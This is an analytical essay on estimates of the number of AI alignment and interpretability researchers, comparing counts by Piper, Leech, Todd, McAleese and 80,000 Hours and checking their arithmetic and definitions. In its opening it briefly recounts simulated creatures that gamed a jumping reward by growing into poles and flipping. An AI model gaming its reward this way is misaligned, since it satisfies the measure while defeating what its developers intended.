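# How many AI alignment and interpretability researchers there are, and where they work

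## What is counted, and the first estimates

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is needed because a machine-learning system gets better at whatever its training rewards, and the reward is often a poor stand-in for what people wanted. *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (Kelsey Piper, 2018), a Vox explainer, describes researchers who wanted simulated creatures to jump and scored them on how high their feet rose above the ground. The creatures instead grew into tall poles and did flips.

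Several people have estimated how many researchers work full time on AI alignment and interpretability. Nobody licenses or registers these researchers, so every total depends on somebody's list and their view of who belongs on it. Most early totals were around 100 or lower. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which is much more detailed, counted about 600 technical workers and 500 non-technical ones.

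### Who counts

The field has never settled on a name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, says in an interview on its website that he uses "AI alignment", following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and that others call the same work "AI control", "AI safety" or "AI risk". A researcher at OpenAI who trains a model to follow instructions more faithfully is doing alignment, but a colleague who makes the same model run faster is not.

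Most counts use a wider category, technical AI safety, which includes alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, robustness (whether a system holds up under noise or attack) and other related technical work. It excludes policy work, such as drafting AI regulation. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, 2022) describes a typical technical safety job. Beth Barnes, then at the Alignment Research Center, was building a test of how close language models are to being able to seek power.

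Interpretability is also part of technical AI safety. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Chris Olah's team at Anthropic, for instance, identifies small subgraphs of a neural network, which it calls circuits, and works out what each one computes. Someone who studies a model only by grading its answers to questions is not doing interpretability, but may well count as a technical safety researcher.

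Sources also differ on who counts as a "researcher". *AI safety researcher career review*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates researchers, who direct the work, from engineers, who build the systems and run the analysis. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (Stephen McAleese, 2022) counts both, along with research analysts, but its technical total excludes people who organise fellowships or make grants.

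Many people work on safety for only part of the week. Their work is better counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the labour of one full-time worker. Two people who each spend 20 hours a week on safety make one FTE. A programmer who writes about alignment in the evenings adds a small fraction to an FTE total but nothing to a headcount of full-time researchers. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours treats the FTE as the ideal unit but says it is hard to estimate.

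The hardest part is deciding where the field ends. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, see the appeal of defining it as all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but argue that this definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. McAleese's definition, for example, covers work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, but excludes work on self-driving cars and biased algorithms, even though both harm people.

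The boundary with ordinary AI research is no clearer. *Diary of a Doomer*, a LessWrong series about twelve years of arguing over AI risk, recounts that once machine-learning researchers took up alignment, it became hard to separate safety research from "capabilities research", which makes systems more powerful. Work on robustness, for example, could count as either, because a system that breaks under noise is both unsafe and bad at its job. Some counts use researchers' motives to decide whom to include. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar, measured the field by funding because it is a little more objective and easier to assess than people. A footnote to one of Farquhar's totals, $9.09 million, excludes anyone working on topics such as auditing and transparency "for other reasons". Under that rule, two people could do identical interpretability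 research and only one be counted.

### Why people count

Most of the early counters wrote for the forums of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where a career or a donation does the most good. One of their standard tests is neglectedness. Other things equal, an additional worker does more good on a problem that few people are working on. McAleese gives this as the reason for counting researchers. If each doubling of the workforce brings the same amount of progress, one more person adds an amount proportional to 1/N, where N is the number already at work. A newcomer to a field of 100 then contributes about three times as much as a newcomer to a field of 300.

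The numbers mostly appear in arguments of this kind. In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, the forum user tlevin (2022) uses a figure of 100 to 200 people to urge early-career effective altruists to try the work for a few months. A LessWrong post from the same year uses a figure of 150 to argue against despair, since slow progress is unsurprising with so few people on the problem. Neither argument would change much if the true number were 80 or 300, which is probably why neither author needed to count carefully.

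Gavin Leech (2020) argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that the field is less neglected than the small numbers imply, because academics in neighbouring subjects produce useful results without calling them AI safety. Readers objected that alignment probably needs people who work on it deliberately. One said it would be odd to call animal welfare well staffed because a huge number of academics study animals. Leech did not think counting the academics' work would change anyone's priorities much, since the field would still be tiny compared with investment in making AI more capable.

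A commenter on the LessWrong post raised a different objection, that headcount measures the wrong thing. In the commenter's view, the difficulty is getting people to work on the right problem, and a group of 20 often beats an effort with thousands of staff. The commenter had also heard top researchers complain that a stream of newcomers with little background was making their environment worse. The post's author replied that there were surprisingly few research agendas, and that more people would produce more of them and improve the odds that one was right. Both sides could accept the same headcount and draw opposite conclusions about whether to recruit.

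### The figures before September 2022

Many readers know the early figures only through the list of past estimates that McAleese compiled in September 2022. At least one entry has the wrong date. McAleese cites Piper's Vox article for an estimate of about 50 people working full time on technical AI safety in 2020, but the article dates from December 2018, and a copy posted on the blog TheWAY (2018) on 27 December 2018 already contains the figure. The later date may come from the EA Handbook (2020), a reading list on the Effective Altruism Forum, which linked to the article on 10 November 2020. Piper reports the figure secondhand, writing that "it has been estimated that around 50 people in the world" do this work, without naming who made the estimate.

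The date affects the growth rate. Suppose the field grew from 50 people to 150 by 2022. It grew by about 32% a year if the count of 50 is from 2018, and by about 73% a year if it is from 2020.

Leech's post of July 2020 is the most informative early source because it compares several lists. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment, and Leech knew of 37 among them who worked on alignment full time. A yearly literature review by the blogger Larks covered about 110 AI researchers who had published in 2019. A mailing list for people interested in AI safety had 400 members, nearly all of them junior. AI Watch, a public database, had 778 names, but Leech warned that many were inactive or worked on other risks. Depending on the list used, any estimate from about 40 to several hundred was defensible.

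McAleese lists a presentation's estimate that fewer than 100 people worked full time on technical alignment in 2021, but gives no basis for the figure.

In 2022, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated on Twitter that there were about 100 AI safety researchers, up from about 30 in 2017. The estimate assumed about ten groups with about ten researchers each. When McAleese's much higher count appeared, Todd commented that the Twitter figure had been "off the top of head" and had missed the last year of growth. Todd revised the estimate to 300 and said it was more likely too high than too low.

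Larsen and Lifland's survey, from late summer 2022, suggests where the ten-by-ten reasoning went wrong. It lists 24 organisations, university labs and individual projects, and gives a rough size for 22 of them. The units vary: "research staff" at MIRI, "employees" at the research company Ought, students in David Krueger's university lab, FTEs at DeepMind, and about 35 "technical staff" at Anthropic, marked with a question mark. Larsen and Lifland sensibly gave no total. Adding up the entries anyway gives roughly 225 to 250, or a little over ten people per entry. Todd's guess about the size of a typical group was therefore quite good, and the people missing from his estimate were in small or new groups that are easy to forget. Even this list is incomplete, since Larsen and Lifland say they know little about the academic work.

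Unlike most of the other estimates, the figure of 100 to 200 in tlevin's post has a footnote explaining its origin. It combines an 80,000 Hours figure of "fewer than 100" for 2017, a figure of "around 50" for 2018, 430 respondents to a survey of effective altruists who said they worked on AI, and a claim that an introductory course on technical safety had close to 100 facilitators. tlevin points out that the survey figure includes governance staff and that most of the facilitators did not do safety research for a living. tlevin changed the estimate from "under 1,000" in an earlier draft after several readers called that far too high.

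The same post shows why counting researchers by how they describe themselves is unreliable. At a conference of effective altruists in Boston, 89 of about 970 attendees listed technical AI safety research as an area of expertise. tlevin checked the first five in alphabetical order and found four undergraduates and a PhD student.

The LessWrong post that gives the figure of 150 mentions it in passing, without a source, and says that ten years earlier the number was "more like five". A few paragraphs later, it puts the field at "around one hundred".

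| Year described | Source | Number | What the number covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Todd, on Twitter in 2022 | about 30 | researchers in AI safety groups | memory |
| 2018 | Piper | about 50 | people working full time on technical AI safety | an earlier estimate, unnamed |
| 2020 | Leech | 37 | full-time researchers who post on the Alignment Forum | Leech's own knowledge of 94 authors |
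| 2021 | a presentation in McAleese's list | fewer than 100 | people working full time on technical alignment | none given |
| 2022 | Todd, on Twitter | about 100 | researchers in AI safety groups | ten groups of ten |
| 2022 | tlevin | 100 to 200 | FTEs in technical AI safety | two older estimates, a survey and a course |
| 2022 | a LessWrong post | about 150 | people working full time on technical AI safety | none given |

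These estimates are not independent measurements, so a curve drawn through them would be a poor guide to the field's growth. The 2022 estimate of 100 to 200 was partly based on the 2018 estimate of 50, so comparing them partly compares a guess with itself. Todd's figures for 2017 and 2022 are easier to compare because they come from one person using the same idea of the field, but Todd produced both from memory in the same Twitter thread and soon tripled the 2022 figure.

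The differences in scope and unit are just as large, as an exchange in the comments under tlevin's post shows. Leech called 100 to 200 a serious undercount, because Leech's own "extremely incomplete" count had reached 300 two years earlier. tlevin replied that Leech had counted 34 safety researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where tlevin knew of a safety group of four; 40 at MIRI, whose website listed nine research staff; and 41 at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had 24 staff in total. Leech explained that the Oxford number included research scholars, because Leech had expected their programme to grow (it did not), and that the Berkeley number included PhD students. For MIRI, well-connected people had told Leech that the institute had many more staff than its website listed.

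Another commenter then pointed out that Leech's 300 included strategy and policy people, who made up about half the field by Leech's estimate. Excluding them leaves about 150, the middle of tlevin's range, so much of the apparent disagreement was about whom to count. Asked for a current figure, Leech guessed that 600 people were working seriously on at least one alignment project. When tlevin explained that the 100 to 200 had meant full-time equivalents and asked for a number in that unit, Leech guessed 350.

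## Counting staff organisation by organisation

Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, has made the two most detailed counts of the field, one in September 2022 and one in September 2025. For each, he listed the organisations that do AI safety work, estimated how many people at each one do that work, and added up the results. He calls this an organisational estimate. Todd used the same method from memory when he estimated ten groups of ten people. Because McAleese published his estimate for each organisation, readers could check the ones they knew about, and many did.

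### The 2022 count

McAleese used four kinds of evidence. He trusted an organisation's own list of its researchers most, then what people who worked there told him, then counts of authors on its publications, and finally LinkedIn's staff figures. For DeepMind, for example, he collected the publications tagged as safety research and counted the different authors. For OpenAI, he first had to sort the publications by hand.

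Each row has a best estimate, a 95% interval and a confidence grade. Anthropic is the only technical row graded "low". McAleese put it at 15 researchers, with a range of 5 to 40. Larsen and Lifland's figure from the same summer, about 35 technical staff, is near the top of that range, but some of those staff were presumably not doing safety research.

The technical list has 22 rows. The five with the widest ranges account for more than half the total:

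| Entry in the 2022 list | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 80 | 15 | 150 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 25 | 5 | 50 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5 | 60 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| The remaining 17 entries | 117 | 64 | 208 |
| Total | 277 | 99 | 558 |

McAleese rounded the total to 300. A separate list of non-technical organisations came to 86 people (range 41 to 203), which he rounded to 100. The often-quoted figure of 400 people in AI safety is the sum of the two rounded numbers, and the unrounded sum is 363.

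McAleese's entry for CHAI depended heavily on judgement. He first put it at 30. A LessWrong commenter checked the centre's website and found perhaps six people doing recognisable alignment research. McAleese then counted 40 people on the same website: eight researchers and research fellows, 21 graduate students and 11 interns. He settled on 25 because he doubted that all 40 worked there full time and thought he had already counted some of them elsewhere. He and the commenter disagreed about whether a student at a safety centre is a safety researcher, and about which of the fellows' projects were alignment research.

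The "Other" row began as a row for people who post on the Alignment Forum, which counted some researchers twice. Thomas Kwa, a commenter, looked at eight people who had written top posts that year and found that four or five were already in the count. Paul Christiano, for instance, worked at the Alignment Research Center and Yudkowsky at MIRI, and both organisations had their own rows. McAleese responded by looking up everyone who had posted in roughly the previous six months and keeping only those who did not work at a listed organisation, which left about 80 people. They included independent researchers, participants in training programmes, and master's and PhD students.

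This fixed the double counting, but the largest row still contained the people whose hours are hardest to estimate. A curve McAleese fitted to the forum's posts implies that about 80 authors had posted once in six months, 16 twice and 6 three times. A single post is weak evidence that its author does alignment research full time.

McAleese also kept editing the list after he published it. He cut MIRI's count from 15 to 10, and in February 2023 he added two university groups with five people between them, so the "2022" total includes later revisions. A second table in the same post, which he used to model growth, adds up to 237. It still has the old figures for MIRI and CHAI, and a row of 50 for the Alignment Forum.

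The non-technical list changed even more. A commenter called Mauricio argued that an early total of 93 should be about 55, partly because two of the organisations had no full-time non-technical research staff. McAleese deleted those two and cut several others, but he also added organisations he had missed, so the total fell only slightly.

### How wide the 2022 range should be

McAleese got the range of 99 to 558 by adding up all the lower bounds and then all the upper bounds. The true total can only be as low as 99 if he overestimated nearly every row by a lot. With a 95% interval, there is roughly a 2.5% chance that a row's true count is below its lower bound. If the errors in different rows are independent, the chance of this happening in both of two given rows is 1 in 1,600, and the chance of it happening in all 22 is negligible.

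When errors are independent, some of them cancel out, and the usual way to combine them is to take the root of the sum of squares. The first step is to find the distance between each estimate and its lower bound, which is 65 for "Other", 20 for CHAI, 15 each for DeepMind and OpenAI, and so on down the list. Squaring these distances and adding them up gives

65² + 20² + 15² + 15² + … = 5,416,

and the square root of 5,416 is about 74. The same calculation with the upper bounds gives 9,485, whose square root is about 97. The range therefore runs from 277 − 74 to 277 + 97, or from roughly 200 to 375. The method is only approximate here, because many of the intervals are lopsided.

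Better information about the "Other" category would have helped most, since it contributes 78% of the sum of squares on the lower side and 52% on the upper side. If McAleese had known that there were exactly 80 independent researchers and students, the range would have shrunk to about 240 to 345.

The errors are probably not fully independent, though, because one person made all the estimates with one idea of who counts as a researcher. If McAleese was too generous in counting graduate students at CHAI, he was probably also too generous with the university groups run by Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman and David Krueger. Errors like this push every row in the same direction instead of cancelling, so a fair range is wider than 200 to 375, though still much narrower than 99 to 558.

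Neither range accounts for organisations missing from the list. McAleese says in a footnote that he probably left some out and that the true figures could be higher.

### The 2025 count

For *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese applied the same method to a much longer list of organisations. He found them through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, also shared data. McAleese then checked the organisations' websites, team pages, LinkedIn and published work. He describes each figure as "an intuitive guess" based on this information.

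The result was about 600 FTEs at 70 technical organisations and about 500 at 49 non-technical ones. The largest technical entries are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, METR (a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do) with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each. In the corrected version of the table, 39 of the 69 rows list five FTEs or fewer, and together they make up about a fifth of the total. Missing a group of three would therefore affect the total much less than a bad guess about one large company, which could shift it by dozens.

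The 2025 table has more rows than its predecessor but less information about each. It has no lower or upper bounds and no confidence grades, so readers cannot tell whether a figure was taken from a complete staff page or inferred from a few papers. It also has no "Other" row. Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy are the only individuals with their own rows, and most other independent researchers are no longer counted unless they belong to one of the listed programmes.

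The scope also widened. In 2022 McAleese defined the field as work to reduce existential risk. When a reader asked whether the 2025 count was limited to misalignment, he replied that it also covered security, interpretability and evaluations, and that the largest share of staff worked on empirical topics such as jailbreaks and robustness. Five entries, totalling 21 FTEs, are in an "AI security" category that the 2022 list did not have.

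Two versions of the 2025 total are in circulation, 620 and 604, and re-adding the table explains why. The original table gave a total of 645 FTEs, but its rows added up to 649. It also listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. When a commenter asked whether the two rows separated the core team from hackathon volunteers, McAleese replied that the second row was a mistake. The corrected table lists Apart Research once, with 30 FTEs, and its rows add up to 629.

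Both versions then subtract 25 FTEs for three entries marked as closed in 2024: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Bowman's group at New York University, and MIRI. MIRI still exists, and appears on the non-technical list as an advocacy organisation with a staff of five. The subtraction lowers the totals from 645 to 620 and from 629 to 604.

McAleese did not update all the totals after the correction. The table's total still reads 645, and the text still refers to 70 organisations, although only 69 rows remain. Similarly, the non-technical table has 45 rows adding up to 489 FTEs, but the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs. These errors are small. The duplicate row inflated the technical total by about 3%, much less than the uncertainty about who belongs on the list.

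No newer edition had appeared by mid-2026. The nearest thing to an update is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which McAleese wrote with eight others. It sorts the field by research agenda instead of by employer and gives rough staffing ranges for many of the agendas, such as 10 to 50 FTEs for work on making models forget dangerous knowledge. McAleese and his co-authors spent only about two hours on each entry. Adding up the ranges would count many people more than once, since the same researchers appear under several agendas.

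### People the list misses

The most serious criticism of the 2025 count came from a researcher at CHAI, who argued that McAleese had measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations" and presented it as the size of the field. The count therefore missed many people who do safety work at places that do not call themselves AI safety organisations, especially universities. The researcher acknowledged that it also included some employees of safety organisations who do other work, but expected the number missed to be larger.

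McAleese agreed, and said the count would miss an academic who divides their time between new alignment methods and ordinary work on language models. He said he might add an "other" category for such people. The CHAI researcher pointed out that some academics work on safety more or less full time but do not use the label. An "other" category for part-time contributors would still leave them out.

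In March 2024, before McAleese made his second count, an Effective Altruism Forum user called Vaipan asked what had happened to the old figure of 400 now that so many new organisations had appeared. McAleese replied by projecting his 2022 total forward at 28% a year, which gives about 580 people. He added that the true number could be much higher, because safety work in academia had probably grown faster than the new organisations had. The 2025 list has more university groups than the 2022 one, but it still includes only those that McAleese came across and recognised as safety groups.

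Publication figures suggest that the missing group is large. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of the harms covered by research at AI conferences, identified 34 accepted papers on AI safety in 2020, 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream venues, and the rest at three AI ethics conferences. To account for all the 2025 papers, McAleese's 604 FTEs would have had to produce more than two each, which seems implausible because many people on the list do work that never goes to a conference.

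The study may define safety more broadly than McAleese does, and some of the rise could come from researchers relabelling work they were already doing. An author who writes one safety paper in a year of other research also counts as only a small fraction of an FTE. Still, safety papers increased about eightfold between 2023 and 2025, while McAleese's total roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. The people on his list could account for that difference only if they had become far more productive.

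Readers also questioned individual rows:

- **CHAI.** The CHAI researcher called the entry of 10 a major undercount and estimated 18 technical FTEs. McAleese's own figure for the centre had been 25 three years earlier, so much of its apparent decline may be an error in the later count.
- **China.** The same researcher noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly describe themselves as working on AI safety. The technical list has one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. McAleese asked for the names of any organisations he had missed.
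- **Frontier companies.** One reader was surprised by how few people the list gives Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members, against 30 on the list. McAleese explained that he had estimated these rows from the companies' research agendas and publications and had included only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he could be too low, because the companies had been growing quickly and many other staff might work on safety some of the time.
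- **Smaller organisations.** Another commenter thought dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing. McAleese said he had not come across the ones the commenter named and would work on adding them.

The non-technical list, by contrast, seems to overcount. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 FTEs on the list, said that the centre covers a very broad range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing the most advanced AI. That would reduce the entry to about six. The researcher expected similar overcounts at other broad institutes. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on AI safety and might sometimes have guessed too high. The similar totals of 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff are therefore poor evidence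 that the two sides of the field are about the same size.

### Do upward revisions imply an undercount?

One commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* tried to estimate the undercount from how McAleese kept raising his estimates for past years. In 2022, McAleese thought there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he put the 2016 number above 100.

The commenter's suggested explanation was that each time McAleese updates the list, he discovers people who have been doing safety research for years and should already have been on it. He then has to raise his figures for those earlier years. If this keeps happening, the current list must also be missing people. Judging by the size of past revisions, the commenter thought the true number for 2025 was probably 50 to 100% higher than the count, or about 900 to 1,200 FTEs.

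McAleese said he revised his figures because he had added organisations and changed how he estimated past staff numbers. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from almost nothing to its current size, but in 2025 he assumed that it had always been its current size. Under the newer assumption, Google DeepMind, founded in 2010 and now listed with 30 safety researchers, already had 30 in 2010. McAleese conceded to another reader that this made his early figures too high.

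His tables make it possible to separate the two reasons. Ten entries in the 2025 table have founding dates of 2016 or earlier, and their current sizes add up to 108 FTEs. If each had instead started with one person and grown steadily until 2025, the 2016 total would be about 33. The same steady-growth calculation on the 2022 list gives about 31. Nearly all of the jump for 2016 therefore came from the changed assumption, so the jump cannot be used to estimate how many people the list is missing today.

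The commenter's basic idea can be tested in a better way, by checking which organisations already existed in 2022 and were left off that year's list. The 604 active FTEs divide as follows:

| Part of the 2025 technical list | Active FTEs |
|---|---|
| Organisations that were also on the 2022 technical list | 223 |
| Organisations founded by 2022 but missing from that list | 143 |
| Organisations founded in 2023 or later | 238 |
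| Total | 604 |

The middle row shows the kind of late discovery the commenter meant. Its 20 entries total 143 FTEs, including 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety and 12 in David Bau's interpretability group. That is about 52% of the 2022 total of 277, which suggests an undercount of that size.

That is probably too high. The 143 reflects the size of these organisations in 2025, and many of them were smaller three years earlier. The 2022 count also already included some of their people in its "Other" row, which covered independent researchers and MATS participants. Subtracting all 80 people in that row leaves 63, an undercount of about 23%. If the 2025 list is incomplete to a similar degree, the corrected total would be between 740 and 920 FTEs, mostly below the commenter's range.

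The table also shows that established organisations contributed little to the increase since 2022. The 17 active organisations on both lists grew from 167 people to 223, and Anthropic and Apart Research account for 51 of the extra 56. The rest of the increase came from organisations that were new or that McAleese had not listed before.

Even 920 could be too low, because this test only detects organisations that McAleese eventually found. A professor who has worked on robustness for ten years without calling it AI safety, for example, is on neither list.

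## Combining several estimates and adding academics

Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours estimated in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* (December 2022) that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, three quarters of them on technical research. He averaged three estimates, one of which included university researchers whose work helps with AI safety but who belong to no safety organisation.

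### From 300 to 400

Four months earlier, Hilton had published an estimate of 300 people in a guide to the problem. He spent three or four hours on it and used a single source, the AI Watch database. He judged what proportion of each organisation's listed staff worked directly on existential risk, and gave a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500.

A reader asked how the field could still have only 300 people after ranking near the top of effective altruists' priorities for most of a decade. Hilton replied that his definition was strict. He did not count people still training for a career in AI safety, or the time he had spent writing the guide. He added that the field had almost no senior people ten years earlier, which left few people to mentor newcomers.

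The new figure took about two days' work. Hilton says it rose from 300 to 400 because the estimate improved, not because the number of researchers changed notably. The two figures are therefore not evidence that the field grew by a third in four months.

He kept the strict definition. Engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers might happen to use do not count, and neither does work on other harms from AI that reduces existential risk only indirectly. He then estimated the number of FTEs in three ways:

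| Input | Technical safety | 90% interval | Governance and strategy | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 | 76 to 536 | 151 | 51 to 359 |
| Method adapted from Leech | 580 | 125 to 1,848 | 100 | 48 to 268 |
| McAleese's 2022 list, slightly re-sorted | 267 | 110 to 552 | 81 | 36 to 193 |

The AI Watch intervals are wide partly because the database has no firm criteria for inclusion. Issa Rice, who began building it in October 2017 with funding from Vipul Naik, looks for public output on AI safety that is more than a rehash of standard arguments. A couple of blog posts can be enough. Rice also includes office managers and other general staff. If an organisation works on several global risks and Rice cannot tell which staff work on AI, Rice adds them all.

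These habits inflate a count, and so do missing dates. Many entries do not show when a person started or left a job, so someone who changed careers years ago can look like a current researcher. Other gaps lower the count, because the database lacks many independent researchers, as well as interns, whom most organisations leave off their staff pages. Hilton tried to correct for this by comparing each organisation's total listed staff, its staff listed for 2022 and the number listed as researchers, but he still had to guess at the result.

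### Averaging the three estimates

Hilton combined the estimates with a geometric mean. For three numbers, this means multiplying them together and taking the cube root:

∛(196 × 580 × 267) = ∛30,352,560 ≈ 312.

The geometric mean of the governance figures is ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107. The technical and governance estimates add up to 419, or about 400, and the technical part is about three quarters of the total.

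A geometric mean suits this problem because people who estimate the size of a field tend to be wrong by a multiple. Suppose the true number is 300 and two people guess 150 and 600. One guess is half the true number and the other is double it, so they are equally wrong in proportion, and their geometric mean is √(150 × 600) = 300. Their ordinary average is 375, because the high guess is further from the true number in absolute terms. An ordinary average of Hilton's three technical figures would have been 348.

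For example, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, an earlier edition of the survey of research agendas, put Alex Altair's research group at 1 to 10 FTEs. The ordinary midpoint of that range is 5.5 and the geometric midpoint is about 3.2. Altair commented on the review that the group had averaged 2.

Hilton's estimate depended more on the choice of inputs than on the choice of average. AI Watch and McAleese's list give almost the same total, 347 and 348 FTEs, though they divide it differently between technical and governance work. The method adapted from Leech gives 680. Without that method, the technical figure would have been √(196 × 267) ≈ 229, not far above the roughly 200 implied by the August estimate. Most of the increase in the technical figure therefore came from the Leech method, the only one that adds academics outside the known organisations.

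This makes the average hard to interpret. The best answer is closer to 580 if those academics belong in the field, because the two estimates that leave them out are then too low by design, and closer to 230 if they don't. The published figure of 312 matches neither definition. In partial defence of the average, Hilton wanted a number that would be truthful across a range of plausible definitions, and 312 is a reasonable compromise between them. But for a reader who has already decided whether to count academics, the inputs are more useful than the average.

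All three inputs also start from organisations that people in the AI safety community already knew about, so a group they had overlooked would probably be missing from each. Hilton made the judgement calls for all three, and he moved some of McAleese's organisations between categories to make the figures consistent. If his idea of "working directly" on existential risk was too narrow, every input would be too low, and averaging them would not correct the error.

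The published interval of 200 to 1,000 seems to allow for some correlation between the errors in the inputs. Hilton combined the ranges by assuming that each estimate was roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Under that assumption, the 90% interval for the total would be roughly 250 to 700 if the errors were fully independent, and roughly 150 to 1,100 if all the inputs erred in the same direction. Hilton's range falls between these two.

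Hilton's separate estimate of people in complementary roles, such as operations staff, is much weaker. For the organisations with enough data in AI Watch, he calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff in 2022, then used the average ratio to estimate the number of support staff in the whole field. This gave 770, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357. The lower end is not credible, since two people could not run the offices of dozens of organisations. It probably results from assuming that the ratio follows a bell curve, which allows extreme values that no real organisation has. The central figure is not much more reliable, because AI Watch includes support staff unevenly. Hilton rounded it to 800, called it highly uncertain and excluded it from his total of 400.

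80,000 Hours later commissioned newer figures from a superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions. It had not yet published them when Todd mentioned them to a reader and guessed that thousands of people were working on misalignment.

### Estimating the academic share

Hilton adapted a method from Leech's 2020 post on the academic contribution to AI safety. Leech took a rough estimate that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI, and multiplied it by the share of their work that is relevant to controlling very advanced systems. Leech did not try to identify individual academics.

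Leech builds that share from four smaller ones:

- **C**, the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable;
- **S**, the share that aims to make present-day systems safe;
- **CS**, the share of capabilities research that also helps to make present-day systems safe;
- **SL**, the share of work on present-day safety that also helps with the long-term problem.

The relevant share is then

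(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

Suppose, using made-up values, that 90% of AI research is about capabilities and 3% is about present-day safety. Suppose also that 5% of the capabilities research helps with present-day safety, and that 10% of work on present-day safety helps in the long term (SL). The relevant share is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.0075, or 0.75%. For 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 675 people. Doubling SL to 20% doubles the answer to 1,350.

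SL appears in both terms, so the whole estimate depends on it. The estimate will be large for someone who thinks that work on today's systems will carry over to much more advanced ones, but someone who thinks the two kinds of system pose entirely different problems will set SL to zero and count no academics. Leech acknowledged that none of the four values is obvious and called the uncertainty in the result vast.

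If all 580 FTEs in Hilton's adapted estimate were academic computer scientists, they would make up about 0.6% of Leech's population, and even the upper bound of 1,848 would be only about 2%. Nobody can estimate a share that small by intuition, and an error of one percentage point adds or removes about 900 people, more than twice Hilton's published total.

Leech also discounted for quality, treating academic work in a neighbouring subject as 80% less effective per unit than work aimed at the long-term problem. Commenters disagreed about this number more than any other. One thought that the effective altruist side of the field produced about 70% of the valuable work despite its small size, which would imply a much steeper discount. Another asked how much less useful research becomes when its author does not know about the risk, and could not rule out either a 10% loss or a 98% loss, a 45-fold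 difference in how much useful work remains.

Leech tested the model by looking for useful academic results, and listed nine from about two decades. A commenter pointed out that the same post named two results from the safety community in 2019 alone that seemed more important. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones that came to mind, so there were probably many more. Neither had a systematic review to settle the question.

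A commenter who was bringing AI models into hospital radiology clinics thought that Leech had left out too much, because companies that deploy machine learning also have strong reasons to make it robust. Leech agreed that industry is more significant, but had left it out because its effort is harder to estimate and the argument needed only a lower bound. The same commenter believed that over 90% of research on explaining AI models does little to reveal how they work. A subfield can therefore grow enormously but add very few people to the count, if the estimate includes only a small share of its researchers.

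A discount for quality is reasonable for measuring progress, which was Leech's aim, but it suits a headcount poorly. If 1,000 academics each do work that is 1% relevant, the formula gives 10 FTEs, although none of them may have heard of alignment. Ten people at a safety organisation would give the same total, but they could be hired, funded or asked to coordinate. Leech used headcount because it was fairly easy to estimate, and invited others to replace it with any measure of productivity on the real problem.

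Hilton changed Leech's shares to fit his own stricter definition and added academics outside computer science. A commenter on his December post objected to drawing any line between researchers who count and those who don't, because many others do work that is technically indistinguishable from that of people "directly working" on existential risk. The commenter added that telling them they don't count could discourage them at a time when concern about AI was spreading among researchers.

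### Counting papers and authors

Publications offer a way to find academics without guessing what share of their work is relevant. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an early attempt by Jan Kirchner and colleagues, collected 707 papers from the preprint site arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. According to a comment on McAleese's 2022 count, the project found fewer than 20 new items in 2017 and more than 400 a year by 2022, with forum posts growing much faster than papers. Most of the authors had written fewer than five items.

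The collection shows a fall in papers after 2019, mainly because Kirchner and colleagues had missed recent ones. They trained a classifier on the articles they had, and it found other relevant papers that were not in the collection.

*Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. Including the forum was important because a count limited to journals and conferences could miss much of those respondents' work.

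Later studies have mostly used conference papers, which are easier to collect and have passed peer review. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Their study is the most useful for estimating headcount because they counted authors as well as papers.

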